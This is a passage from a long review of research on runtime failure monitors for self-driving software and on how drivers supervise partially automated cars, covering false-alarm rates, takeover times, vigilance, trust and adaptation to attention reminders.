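Companies can also train a monitor on disengagements from earlier test drives. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) used 2,549 disengagements from six months of BMW test drives around Munich. The data consisted of the ten seconds before each disengagement and an equal number of ten-second stretches without one.

One network learned from the car's speed, steering and acceleration, another from camera images and a third from the car's planned paths. The combined monitor averages their estimates of the probability of failure, then averages the result over the last three seconds so that one odd reading does not set off the alarm. Planned paths were more useful than the car's motion early on, but motion was slightly more useful in the final three seconds, when the car had begun to react.

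The combined monitor predicted over 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate below 15%. This is the most impressive of the older results because the data came from real traffic and the warning came early. But half of the test sequences ended in a disengagement, a much higher share than in ordinary driving. If the monitor flagged 15% of ordinary driving, the alarm would be on for about nine minutes of every hour.

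With this method, a test driver's intervention can expose a failure that the car did not detect, but the monitor also learns from the driver's mistakes. If a driver trusts the car and lets a dangerous manoeuvre pass, the monitor learns to treat that manoeuvre as safe.

### Forecasting a safety measure

A monitor can also forecast a physical quantity, such as how far the car will be from the centre of its lane. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, set a limit of 5 metres and defined the safety measure as

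y = distance from the centre − 5 metres

The car violates the requirement when y reaches zero. The monitor uses the weather, the last three seconds of y and the steering network's outputs to forecast y for the next three seconds. The forecast is a range of values with probabilities, so engineers can choose how cautious to be. Suppose the median forecast puts the car 3.8 metres from the centre, but there is a 0.5% chance of 5.2 metres or more. A monitor that uses the 99.5th percentile would raise an alarm, but one that uses the median would not.

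The best of the four forecasting models was the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network designed for data that change over time. Its results in the driving test show what the extra caution costs:

| Forecast value used | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 63% | 88% |
| 95th percentile | 92% | 71% |
| 99.5th percentile | 98.5% | 60.5% |

Sharifi and colleagues had only about 51 minutes of driving data, but far more data for a second test, on an aircraft taxiing along a runway. At the most cautious setting, the monitor caught practically every case of the aircraft straying too far from the centreline, with a precision of 92%. It also caught 93% of the cases in which the aircraft pointed too far off course, but with a precision of only 31%. Sharifi and colleagues expected the lower precision because these violations were rarer.

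The method needs accurate measurements of the quantity it forecasts. A simulator provides the car's true distance from the lane centre, but a real car has to measure it, possibly with the same camera that is causing the failure.

### Monitors for newer driving software

Recent studies test monitors on more complete driving software, including end-to-end planners, which output a planned path. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RiskMonitor, a monitor trained to predict whether a planned path would run into another road user. It uses the planner's internal data, and its better version also compares the planned path with the predicted paths of other road users.

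Xiong and colleagues made a simulated car brake to a standstill whenever the predicted risk was high. This cut the collision rate of one planner from 63.9% to 23.7%, which is good evidence that a monitor can prevent crashes as well as predict them. But the scenarios were deliberately dangerous, so the test could not measure how often the car would stop unnecessarily in normal traffic. In that simulation, where about half of the samples led to a collision, the monitor could catch half of the collisions with 95% precision. On recordings of real traffic, its precision at the same detection rate was between 46.5% and 63.1%, depending on the planner.

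A monitor may not need to see inside the driving network to predict failures. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested this with a planner called VAD. Each monitor's score is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A monitor that used VAD's internal data scored 0.868. One that used only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path scored 0.924, and adding the internal data brought no measurable improvement. This is useful for a carmaker that buys its driving software from a supplier and cannot inspect the network.

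Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about internal data in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. When predicting failures two seconds ahead, their monitor scored 0.833 on the same scale, compared with 0.715 for a method based on temporal consistency. The two papers cover different failures, so they don't contradict each other. But a good monitor of speed and planned path might do just as well, so this result doesn't show that internal data are necessary.

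*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes a monitor for Baidu's Apollo driving software, tested in simulated motorway and junction scenarios. The monitor reads the messages between Apollo's modules and estimates the risk of a collision in the next three seconds. It predicted all 25 motorway collisions, with a median warning of 4.2 seconds, and 98 of 99 junction collisions, with a median warning of 2.8 seconds. A simple rule based on time to collision (the distance to another vehicle divided by the closing speed) gave only 1.1 seconds of warning at the junction.

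The monitor also gave many false alarms. Cheng and colleagues set the motorway threshold to flag about 5% of safe frames, but a drive has hundreds of frames. The reported precision implies at least one false alarm in 42 of the 50 safe drives, which lasted about 20 seconds on average. Alarms this frequent will also precede many crashes by chance, so the 4.2-second warning time probably overstates how well the monitor predicts crashes. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of safe frames, the monitor still gave false alarms in 30 of the 50 safe drives and missed four of the 25 collisions.

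### A hundred false alarms for each true one

All these tests contain far more danger than ordinary driving. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor catches 95% of dangerous miles and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe ones. In a million miles, it would catch 95 of the 100 dangerous miles and raise false alarms on 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones. That is about 105 false alarms for each true one, or a precision of 0.9%.

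In general, if p is the share of miles that are dangerous, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

precision = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

In a test where half the miles were dangerous, the same monitor would have 99% precision. To have only one false alarm per true alarm on the road, it would have to raise a false alarm on only about one safe mile in 10,500.

Even a limit of a 1% chance of a false alarm per mile is hard to meet. A monitor that checks the road 20 times a second makes 2,400 checks per mile at 30 mph. If false alarms on successive checks were independent, each check could have a false-alarm rate of only about four in a million. The real requirement is looser because whatever triggers a false alarm usually lasts for many frames, but it is still much stricter than the 1% or 5% per frame that researchers commonly use.

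Engineers can raise the alarm threshold, but then the monitor misses more failures. These illustrative settings show the choice, per million miles:

| Setting | Dangerous miles missed | False alarms | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, false alarms on 5% | 1 | 49,995 | 505 |
| Catches 95%, false alarms on 1% | 5 | 9,999 | 105 |
| Catches 70%, false alarms on 0.1% | 30 | 1,000 | 14 |
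| Catches 40%, false alarms on 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 2.5 |

Grewal et al. and Sharifi et al. both weight missed failures more heavily in their scoring than false alarms, which Sharifi et al. describe as an inconvenience. This is reasonable for a machine that responds to every alarm. But a person who drives 10,000 miles a year with the 95% monitor would get about two false alarms a week and one true alarm a year, and might well stop paying attention. If drivers respond to 30% of the most sensitive monitor's alarms, it protects them on about 30 of the 100 dangerous miles. If they respond to 90% of the alarms from the monitor that catches 70%, it protects them on 63, so the monitor that misses more failures would be safer.

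SelfOracle's false alarms came in bad weather, when many drivers would accept a reminder to pay attention even if the car was driving safely. They would lose trust much sooner in an alarm that went off on a clear, empty road.

### Enough time to act

Suppose again that a car is travelling at 25 m/s towards a stopped car and needs 65 metres to stop by itself. A three-second warning comes 75 metres away, so the car can stop in time if it brakes at once. A driver who needs the 8 to 10 seconds that Bloomfield and colleagues give for a comfortable takeover would need a warning at least 200 metres away, plus the braking distance. Even a seven-second warning is short for someone who has been reading. Kuhn notes that regaining control in Level 3 and above can take up to half a minute.

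Grewal and colleagues treat three seconds as enough time to avoid a failure at 30 mph, which may be true for an attentive driver. In partial automation the driver should already be watching, so a short warning could help, although a driver who is watching may have already seen the danger and one who isn't may need more time than the monitor can give. A monitor is more useful to drivers if it detects conditions that last for minutes, such as fog or a dirty camera. Tesla's detection of poor visibility is meant to do this.

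A driverless vehicle can respond to a warning immediately, and the response can be mild. Kuhn describes an experiment in which a small autonomous car used an autoencoder to recognise unfamiliar corridors. It slowed down in them and avoided collisions. A needless slowdown delays the trip by a few seconds. With 105 false alarms for each true one, a response is worthwhile if the harm it prevents after a true alarm is more than 105 times the harm it causes after a false one. Easing off the accelerator will often meet this condition, but an emergency stop on a motorway with a lorry close behind may not.

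Waymo's fleet drives roughly 550,000 miles a day, so a false alarm on 1% of miles would mean about 5,500 needless calls to remote staff a day. Staff cannot deal with this many alarms as they happen. The car would also have to slow down or stop before asking for help.

Stopping requires a safe plan, and some faults don't look dangerous at first. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers commands that keep the car safe for the moment but make it impossible to complete its task. In the paper's simulations, conventional safety checks did not detect these faults, and success depended on both early detection and an effective fallback.

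### Shared blind spots

A monitor adds little protection if it fails in the same situations as the driving software. Grewal and colleagues point out that SelfOracle's only link to the driving network is their shared training data. If that data includes many examples of a situation that the network handles badly, SelfOracle's autoencoder will classify the situation as normal.

A driving network trained on labels that ignored cargo could classify the space behind a lorry's tailgate as free even when steel beams extend into it. The members of an ensemble trained on the same labels would all make the same error, so the variance between their predictions would be low. An autoencoder might reconstruct the beams badly, but they cover so few pixels that the total error could stay below the threshold. A monitor that reads only the messages between the software's modules would not detect the error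 either, because every module would be using the same incorrect map.

Besides a laser scanner, disengagement data could help, because a test driver would probably brake for the beams however they were labelled. The monitor would need enough such cases to learn from. Simple physical rules, such as those based on time to collision, avoid the problem of bad training data, but time to collision can't be calculated for an object the software has not detected.

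Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce the monitor's blind spots by searching for them. Their program measures the monitor's errors in each simulated drive, creates more drives similar to those with large or varied errors, and retrains the monitor on the results. After six hours, the monitor detected 31% of the dangerous motorway frames it had previously missed and 48% of those at the junction. This was better than retraining on random drives or on drives chosen for their collisions, but most of the known blind spots remained. The search varied only how the surrounding vehicles moved, so it could not have produced a lorry with protruding beams.

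## Experiments on how drivers rely on automation

A monitor's warning helps only if the driver responds, and a partially automated car often fails without warning. To find out what drivers do, psychologists put people in a simulator or on a closed track, let the automation drive for a while and then make it fail. Each experiment gives an estimate of m, the share of failures that drivers miss, but only for one kind of failure under the conditions tested.

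### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 Volvo employees on a test track. Each supervised a Volvo that steered itself almost perfectly behind another car for half an hour, mostly at 70 km/h. Then the car in front swerved and revealed an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. Drivers could briefly see the obstacle from a bend 14 seconds before they reached it, and had about three seconds left after the swerve.

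In the first experiment the Volvo braked by itself, and 24 of the 30 drivers did nothing. One was asleep. In the later experiments the Volvo didn't brake, so anyone who did nothing hit the obstacle. The team also gave these drivers more help:

| Preparation | Reminders during the drive | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Watch the road | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| 30 minutes of training | Watch the road | 7 of 30 (23%) |
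| 30 minutes of training | Watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 of 30 (30%) |

Altogether, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed. With so few drivers, the true share could plausibly be between 19% and 39%. The training had explicitly covered objects on the road that the car would not detect.

All five drivers in the manual-only group who hit the bag had their eyes on the road for the last five seconds. One was about to steer but thought the car would go round the bag by itself. Across the three groups, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who didn't. They gave these ratings after the event, so some who crashed may have reported high trust to explain why they had done nothing.

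The phrase "eyes on threat and hands on wheel" in the paper's subtitle fits some of the crashes better than others. Among the trained drivers, 38% of those who crashed glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. Of the nine drivers who crashed despite reminders to hold the wheel, two weren't holding it 15 seconds before the collision. Inattention therefore contributed to some crashes, but it can't explain those of the drivers who watched the bag until they hit it.

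Nobody drove the same route by hand, so the study can't show how many people would have hit the bag in an ordinary car. Two of the five drivers in the manual-only group also said they had deliberately chosen not to intervene, which is not unreasonable when the obstacle is a rubbish bag on a test track.

### What drivers hear beforehand

Körber, Baseler and Bengler tested whether a few minutes of introduction to an automated car could change how much people rely on it. In *Introduction Matters*, 40 participants spent 17 minutes on a simulated motorway in a Level 3 car, which let them do another task while it drove. One group received a reassuring introduction and the other a cautious one.

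FAAC's *Driver Research*, a blog post from a simulator company, describes how the two groups were prepared differently. Both watched the same video, but the cautious group's version had an extra scene at the end in which a driver takes over. The cautious group read that a takeover could happen at any time, and the reassured group read that it was possible but unlikely. In a practice drive of about two minutes, the reassured group then practised taking over on an empty road, while the cautious group had to avoid a broken-down vehicle.

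Later in the drive, the car met an obstacle it could not handle. The reassured group took control 1.15 seconds later on average than the cautious group, and six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the cautious group did. If there were 20 people in each group, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 50. The reassured group had also spent less time looking at the road.

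The cautious group had also practised an emergency very like the real one, so the difference in crashes may be partly due to practice rather than trust. There was also no group with a neutral introduction, so the effect of the reassurance can't be separated from the effect of the caution. The accounts of optional takeovers seem to conflict. The paper's abstract gives the reassured group higher odds of overruling the car, while FAAC reports that the cautious group took control more often.

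In a test described in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the obstacle came into view three seconds before the car issued a take-over request, so a driver who was watching the road could act before the request.

### How long a takeover takes

Zhang and colleagues left that experiment out of their meta-analysis because they couldn't tell what the drivers had responded to. They defined takeover time as the time from a request or a critical event to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. They collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants.

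The mean take-over time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages from individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers take longer when they are given more time, so these times reflect when drivers are willing to take over as well as how quickly they can.

Comparisons within the same experiment are more informative, because everything else stays the same:

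| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and without another task | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Sound, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes and sound come from five or fewer studies each. The gap between a handheld device and a hands-free visual task is large, probably because a driver has to put the device down first. This matters for partial automation, where drivers aren't supposed to be holding anything but often have a phone within reach.

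Averages also hide the slowest drivers. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite an experiment in which young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. Takeover times usually have a long tail on the slow side. If these follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for such data, the median is 3.23 seconds and the 95th percentile is

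3.23 × e^(1.645 × 0.469) ≈ 7.0 seconds

One driver in 20 would therefore need more than seven seconds, the time that many experiments allow for the whole takeover. The situation wasn't urgent, so some of the slow drivers may not have hurried. But drivers who never react have no takeover time to include in the average, so the average can look good even when several participants do nothing.

Touching the brake is also only the start of a takeover. Liang and her co-authors compared the time researchers recommend giving drivers with the time drivers took to act. Drivers took 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommendations allowed another 6 seconds. The total of 8.65 seconds fits the 8 to 10 seconds that Bloomfield and colleagues give for a comfortable takeover, so the short times in the meta-analysis don't contradict their figure.

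Liang and colleagues note that if a request comes much earlier than this, drivers may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it.

### Hands-free driving

Hands-free partial automation removes the last physical link between the driver and the steering. The German car industry association VDA lists concerns that drivers will watch the road less, take longer to get their hands back on the wheel, do other things more often and lose track of their role. Two recent experiments address how long drivers take to get their hands back on the wheel, and one also addresses how much they watch the road.

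Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025), in *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better During a Level-2 Silent Failure?*, studied failures that the car doesn't detect and so can't warn of. On average, drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds, and drivers with their hands off after 8.5 seconds. Every hands-on driver acted before the car crossed the lane boundary. At 25 m/s, a car would travel 120 metres in the extra 4.8 seconds.

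This seems to conflict with the Volvo result, where reminders to hold the wheel didn't reduce crashes. The results probably differ because the cars failed in different ways. Someone holding the wheel may feel the car begin to wander, but can't feel whether it has detected a rubbish bag. The Volvo comparison was also too small to settle the matter, since reliably detecting a real difference between 23% and 30% would take about 700 drivers in each group, and there were 30.

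Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, examined seeing a hazard separately from reacting to it. In a simulator at Leeds, 48 people drove through a town at 30 mph, both manually and with hands-free automation, in daylight and after dark. They encountered pedestrians who stepped into the road or stopped at the kerb, and oncoming cars that turned across their path or waited. An eye tracker recorded when they first looked at each hazard.

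Drivers generally saw the hazards just as early with automation as without it. In one case, a pedestrian on the left who stayed on the pavement, they looked earlier with automation. But they braked or steered later. These times count from the moment the hazard became real, so a negative number means that the driver acted beforehand:

| Hazard | Driving by hand | Hands-free automation |
|---|---|---|
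| Pedestrian from the left | −0.58 s | 0.39 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s | 0.66 s |
| Car turning across | −1.64 s | −0.59 s |

At 30 mph, a car travels about 13 metres during a one-second delay. Drivers using automation were also much less likely to take precautions for pedestrians who might have stepped out but didn't. Lee and colleagues' statistical model implies that after dark, a typical driver would react to such a pedestrian on the right about 42% of the time when driving by hand and 5% of the time with automation. The exact size of the difference is uncertain, but drivers clearly reacted less often with automation.

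The experiment probably exaggerates the delay in one respect, because the instructions asked drivers to keep the automation on as much as possible, and braking gently for a pedestrian who might step out would have switched it off. But drivers waited longer to act even though the conditions were otherwise a best case for supervision. The researchers had told them that the car could not detect any hazards, and an event occurred about once a minute.

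### Watching for 40 minutes

The Leeds drives lasted about nine minutes each, too short for boredom to have much effect. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton looked for a vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over time that Bainbridge had warned about, in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018). Their drivers watched for hazards in a simulated automated car. By the end of the drive, they detected 30% fewer hazards than at the beginning (Space Daily, *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?*, 2018) and tended to react more slowly.

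In a follow-up, drivers' ability to react fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019). Greenlee, the lead author, said in Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) that drivers were clearly not staying alert and that the problem got worse over time.

People also get tired when they drive by hand, so the decline matters most if automation makes it steeper. Lee and colleagues describe a later experiment in which Greenlee's group compared manual and partially automated driving over 40 minutes. Drivers pressed a button whenever they noticed a hazard. Overall performance was about the same in both conditions, but it fell further during the automated drive. False alarms also became more likely.

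The false alarms help to show what went wrong. A driver who misses hazards may just have become more reluctant to press the button, but such a driver would also press it less often when nothing was wrong. Psychologists separate the two with a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of hazards detected) − z(share of harmless events reported)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a driver starts by detecting 90% of hazards and reporting 5% of harmless events, and ends at 75% and 10%. Then d′ falls from 2.9 to 2.0. The driver has become worse at telling danger from safety, and changing how readily he presses the button would not fix that.

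*Mind the road*, a simulator study that also recorded brain activity, found no overall effect of time or automation on reactions to hazards. It does report that reaction times rose slightly over time under partial automation and stayed fairly level in manual driving, which is the same pattern as Greenlee's but much smaller.

Peter Hancock, a critic of this research, argues that the vigilance decrement is a product of the laboratory, where an experimenter makes people keep watch over something dull. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* replies that similar lapses occur outside the laboratory, and gives automated driving as an example. This only partly answers Hancock, because Greenlee's experiments were also simulator sessions in which a researcher asked people to watch for hazards. But partial automation also requires drivers to keep watch, so even a decrement caused by being made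 to do so would be a problem in a car.

### Losing trust and regaining it

*The More You Know* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2019) measured drivers' trust repeatedly during simulated drives. In the first experiment, every driver had to take over at the car's request, and some also experienced a malfunction. Trust rose gradually while the car drove well, dropped after a takeover or malfunction, and recovered within the session as the car drove on without further trouble.

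The Volvo experiments suggest that trust can recover too quickly after a failure. Fifteen minutes before the 16 drivers with the two-page manual reached the rubbish bag, their car had drifted into the next lane, and six of them had not corrected it. Yet 31% of the group hit the bag, compared with 27% of the 60 trained drivers, who had seen no drift. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust may have returned within those 15 minutes, or that a failure of one kind doesn't prepare people for another. The second explanation seems at least as likely to me, because drivers who see a car drift learn something about its lane-keeping but nothing obvious about how it will respond to a rubbish bag.

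A car can also lose people's trust by explaining its actions wrongly, even if it doesn't drive badly. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people short simulated videos of an autonomous car that explained its actions aloud and on its dashboard. Participants judged the car from the viewpoint of a passenger, not a supervising driver. They saw each situation three times, with identical driving but different explanations. In one version, the car explained its action correctly, for example by saying that it was braking for a pedestrian. In another, it described the action correctly but gave a wrong reason, such as a cyclist. In the third, it got both the action and the reason wrong.

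| Explanation | Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | Share who would rely on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.2 | 37% |
| Wrong reason | 3.7 | 24% |
| Wrong reason and wrong action | 2.8 | 16% |

Confidence fell further when doing what the car said would have caused an accident. Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that explanations affected ratings of the driving, but the participants' reaction was reasonable, because a car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist may have misidentified the pedestrian and could behave worse next time. Losing trust is a mistake only if the fault is confined to the explanation. The study can't show how long the effect lasts or whether people would stop using such a car, because it recorded ratings of videos that lasted 10 to 30 seconds.

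None of these experiments compared the same failure at the start and end of a drive, so they can't show whether early failures do more damage. There is reason to expect early and late failures to do different kinds of damage. Early on, a driver has had little good experience with the system and may respond to a failure by switching it off permanently. Later, the same driver may be paying less attention and so be more likely to crash. An early failure that harms nobody could be useful, since people in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis took back control a second faster the second time they had to.

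### Tests of remedies

Reminders to watch the road clearly change where people look. In the first Volvo experiment, which had no reminders, 11 of 30 drivers looked away for more than eight seconds at some point, and one stared at the middle of the steering wheel for almost 40. With reminders and the two-page manual, none of the 16 drivers looked away for that long. It is harder to say how many crashes the reminders prevented, because every driver who faced an obstacle without automatic braking got reminders, which leaves no comparison group. Since 28% of these drivers still crashed, reminders aren't enough on their own, though they may prevent some crashes.

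NHTSA, the US highway safety agency, tested ways of getting distracted drivers to look up and take over, and found that the most effective ones included a non-visual signal. This agrees with the meta-analysis and makes sense, because a driver looking at a phone won't see a light on the dashboard.

Training has had mixed results. After half an hour of classroom training with videos of the car's limits, 27% of the Volvo drivers still crashed. Nobody in Körber's cautious group crashed after an introduction that included a two-minute practice drive. The cars and tests were too different for a direct comparison, and most of the Volvo drivers were trained between a day and two weeks before the test. Still, it would be worth testing whether avoiding one obstacle in practice prevents more crashes than hearing about many.

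Another approach is to let the car help only when the driver is distracted. *Adaptive automation* describes a simulator test in which an eye tracker switched the automation on when the driver looked away. This keeps the person as the main driver, but it could teach people that looking away is safe. The test was poorly suited to detecting this effect, since each drive lasted 350 seconds with no other traffic or emergencies, and participants earned a score for doing well at the distracting task. Victor and colleagues suggest shared control, in which the driver has to keep steering along with the car, but they did not test it.

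Better information about a system can increase people's reliance on it as well as correct it. In Kraus and colleagues' second experiment, people who received fuller information about the system beforehand didn't lose trust after a takeover. Maintaining trust improves safety only if the trust was justified. Kaufman and colleagues cite research on other AI systems in which non-experts failed to notice wrong explanations and believed the system. They also report that explanations reduced over-reliance in some studies and increased it in others.

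A display of the car's confidence would have a similar weakness. It could warn the driver about fog or faded lane markings, but in a silent failure like the one Hussain and colleagues staged, it would probably show high confidence just when the driver needed to intervene. A driver who had learned to look up only when the displayed confidence dropped would then be worse off than one without a display.

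### Differences from real driving

Failures are far more common in experiments than on the road. The Volvo drivers met an obstacle after about 22 miles. At ten dangerous failures per million miles, an owner would drive about 4,600 times as far between failures and have far more time to grow complacent. Participants also know that someone is watching them, and the Volvo drivers had two staff members in the car. For both reasons, experiments may underestimate how often drivers miss failures.

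The lack of danger in these experiments biases the results in the other direction. Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, and some of the Volvo drivers who crashed said that hitting the target in a controlled test probably wouldn't have been dangerous. They might have braked for the same object on a motorway. The 28% can't be corrected for these opposing errors, so it is better evidence that attentive drivers can fail to act than of how often they do.

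Simulators may distort takeover times less than expected. In a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found that more realistic simulators didn't give significantly different times, although only five of the studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. This gap is weak evidence about simulators, because test drivers who are paid to watch the road would be expected to react faster than volunteers with a phone or a book.

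The participants also often differ from typical drivers. Volvo tested its own employees, and the participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study had an average age of under 24. The driving sessions described here lasted 40 minutes or less where their length was stated, whereas an owner may use the same system every day for years.

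## Drivers on real roads and in surveys

Researchers study drivers over weeks rather than minutes by lending volunteers cars fitted with cameras and recording their ordinary trips. The drivers decide when to switch the automation on, and they seldom encounter a dangerous failure. These studies therefore show how drivers divide their attention, but they can't be used to estimate m, the share of failures that drivers miss.

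### A month with a Volvo

Much of this work comes from MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, followed 29 people around Boston who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system steers and controls speed, but drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. Analysts searched the video from 8,620 miles of motorway driving for "visual-manual" activities, such as eating, grooming, holding a phone or pressing buttons. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the team split the drivers into three groups:

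| Group | Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Distracted driving by hand, weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 2.6 |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 3.0 |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 25.9 |

Groups A and B at first engaged in fewer distracting activities with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the end they engaged in more. Over the whole month, only group C was more distracted with the system on, although IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) states that all three groups were. Weighted by hours, groups A and B were each distracted for about 11% of their time with Pilot Assist, compared with 14% and 12%, respectively, without it.

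The increases in groups A and B are also based on very little driving. Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a combined 36 minutes in the second fortnight, so 24.7% of that time is about nine minutes. The drivers spent nearly all of those nine minutes eating, drinking, grooming or doing similar things, and their use of phones and the car's controls fell. One driver who spent several minutes eating could account for much of the change.

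Group C's result is more reliable because it comes from almost 26 hours with the system on. From the start, these drivers were distracted for about a third of that time, roughly twice as much as when they drove by hand. They often held a phone but were rarely seen typing on it. The researchers had recruited people who drove more on motorways, and had given them training that stressed the system's benefits instead of its limits. Either difference could have affected the result, as could the software. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, the 2025 journal version by Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, suggests that heavy use on roads where the system works well may explain the early distraction.

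Drivers in group A also took both hands off the wheel more often, going from 0.5% to 6.2% of the time they used Pilot Assist, while in group B the share stayed near zero. According to a correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), which covers an earlier analysis of group A, drivers were 17 times as likely to do this after a month as at the start. In the later paper, the odds were about 17 times as high compared with driving by hand, and about 10 times as high compared with the first fortnight. IIHS seems to have applied the larger number to the wrong comparison. Both estimates are very uncertain because 6.2% of group A's time was less than four minutes.

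*A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior*, a study for the AAA Foundation, the research arm of an American motoring organisation, followed drivers for longer. People new to partial automation at first paid more attention to the road with it than without it. After six to eight weeks, their attention under automation had fallen significantly on the simpler motorway. Brain recordings showed no sign of reduced engagement, so the change may have been more in where people looked than in how alert they were. The early caution matches groups A and B, and suggests that a short trial of a new system will overstate how attentive its drivers will be later.

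### Learning to quiet the reminders

Most partially automated cars try to correct drivers' inattention with reminders. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how 14 drivers adapted to the reminders in a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot. None had used partial automation before, and each had the car for a month.

Autopilot estimated the driver's attention from the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it showed a small icon, a written instruction and a flashing blue light. If the driver did nothing, it added sounds, and finally it slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and got 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles.

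| | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that stopped at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 | +26% |
| Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 | −64% |

Drivers triggered more reminders but let fewer escalate. Around the first-stage alerts, the share of time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. In both weeks, drivers with their hands off took about 2.8 seconds to put one back, but in week 4 they let go again about a second sooner after the alert stopped. They also looked away from the road more and spent more time on other activities.

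Mueller and colleagues conclude that people learned how long they could do something else before the car alerted them. They also find this encouraging, because drivers who can learn one set of rules could learn a better one. The effect on safety is hard to judge. Long lapses are more dangerous than short ones, so fewer escalations should help, but very frequent short lapses may leave little supervision between them. The team coded behaviour only around the alerts, so the study can't show how attentive drivers were during the many miles without one.

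The steering sensor also sometimes failed to detect hands that were on the wheel. In about half of the first-stage alerts with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel. The same was true in eight of the nine lockouts that the cameras captured well enough to check. These drivers may have been holding the wheel too lightly and not looking at the screen. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so a punishment that works on most drivers may not work on the worst.

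Tesla has since added a driver-facing camera to the checks. MIT's Pnina Gershon warns that drivers can adapt to cameras too. According to the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics, she uses the term "check behaviors" for glances at the road that last just long enough to avoid an alert.

### Hands-free systems and Full Self-Driving

Gershon also led a study of Cadillac's Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. American Press' *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (2021) reports that she found a high degree of "collaboration" between driver and system, although she had expected people to switch it on when it became available and off when they left the motorway. Drivers who keep taking part in this way are at least not leaving all the driving to the car.

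Most evidence on Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is also partial automation despite its name, comes from what owners say. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 users, several of whom put their usage at 90% or more. Those users would get little practice at driving by hand. But the sample is small and made up of volunteers from an enthusiastic community of owners, so it can't show how common such heavy use is.

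Some people rely on the system because they drive badly without it. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, summarising a New York Times report of September 2026, describes a 72-year-old who struggles to see at night and credits her Tesla with avoiding a pedestrian. The system may well make her night driving safer, but she is also less able to catch its mistakes at night, so the benefit depends on how rarely it makes them.

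Carscoops also describes a mistake that can happen even when the software works correctly. Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach who had used the system for years, bent down for his phone, believing the system was on. It was off, and his car crossed into oncoming traffic. A habit that is usually harmless with the automation on becomes very dangerous when the driver wrongly believes it is on.

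### Taking back control in traffic

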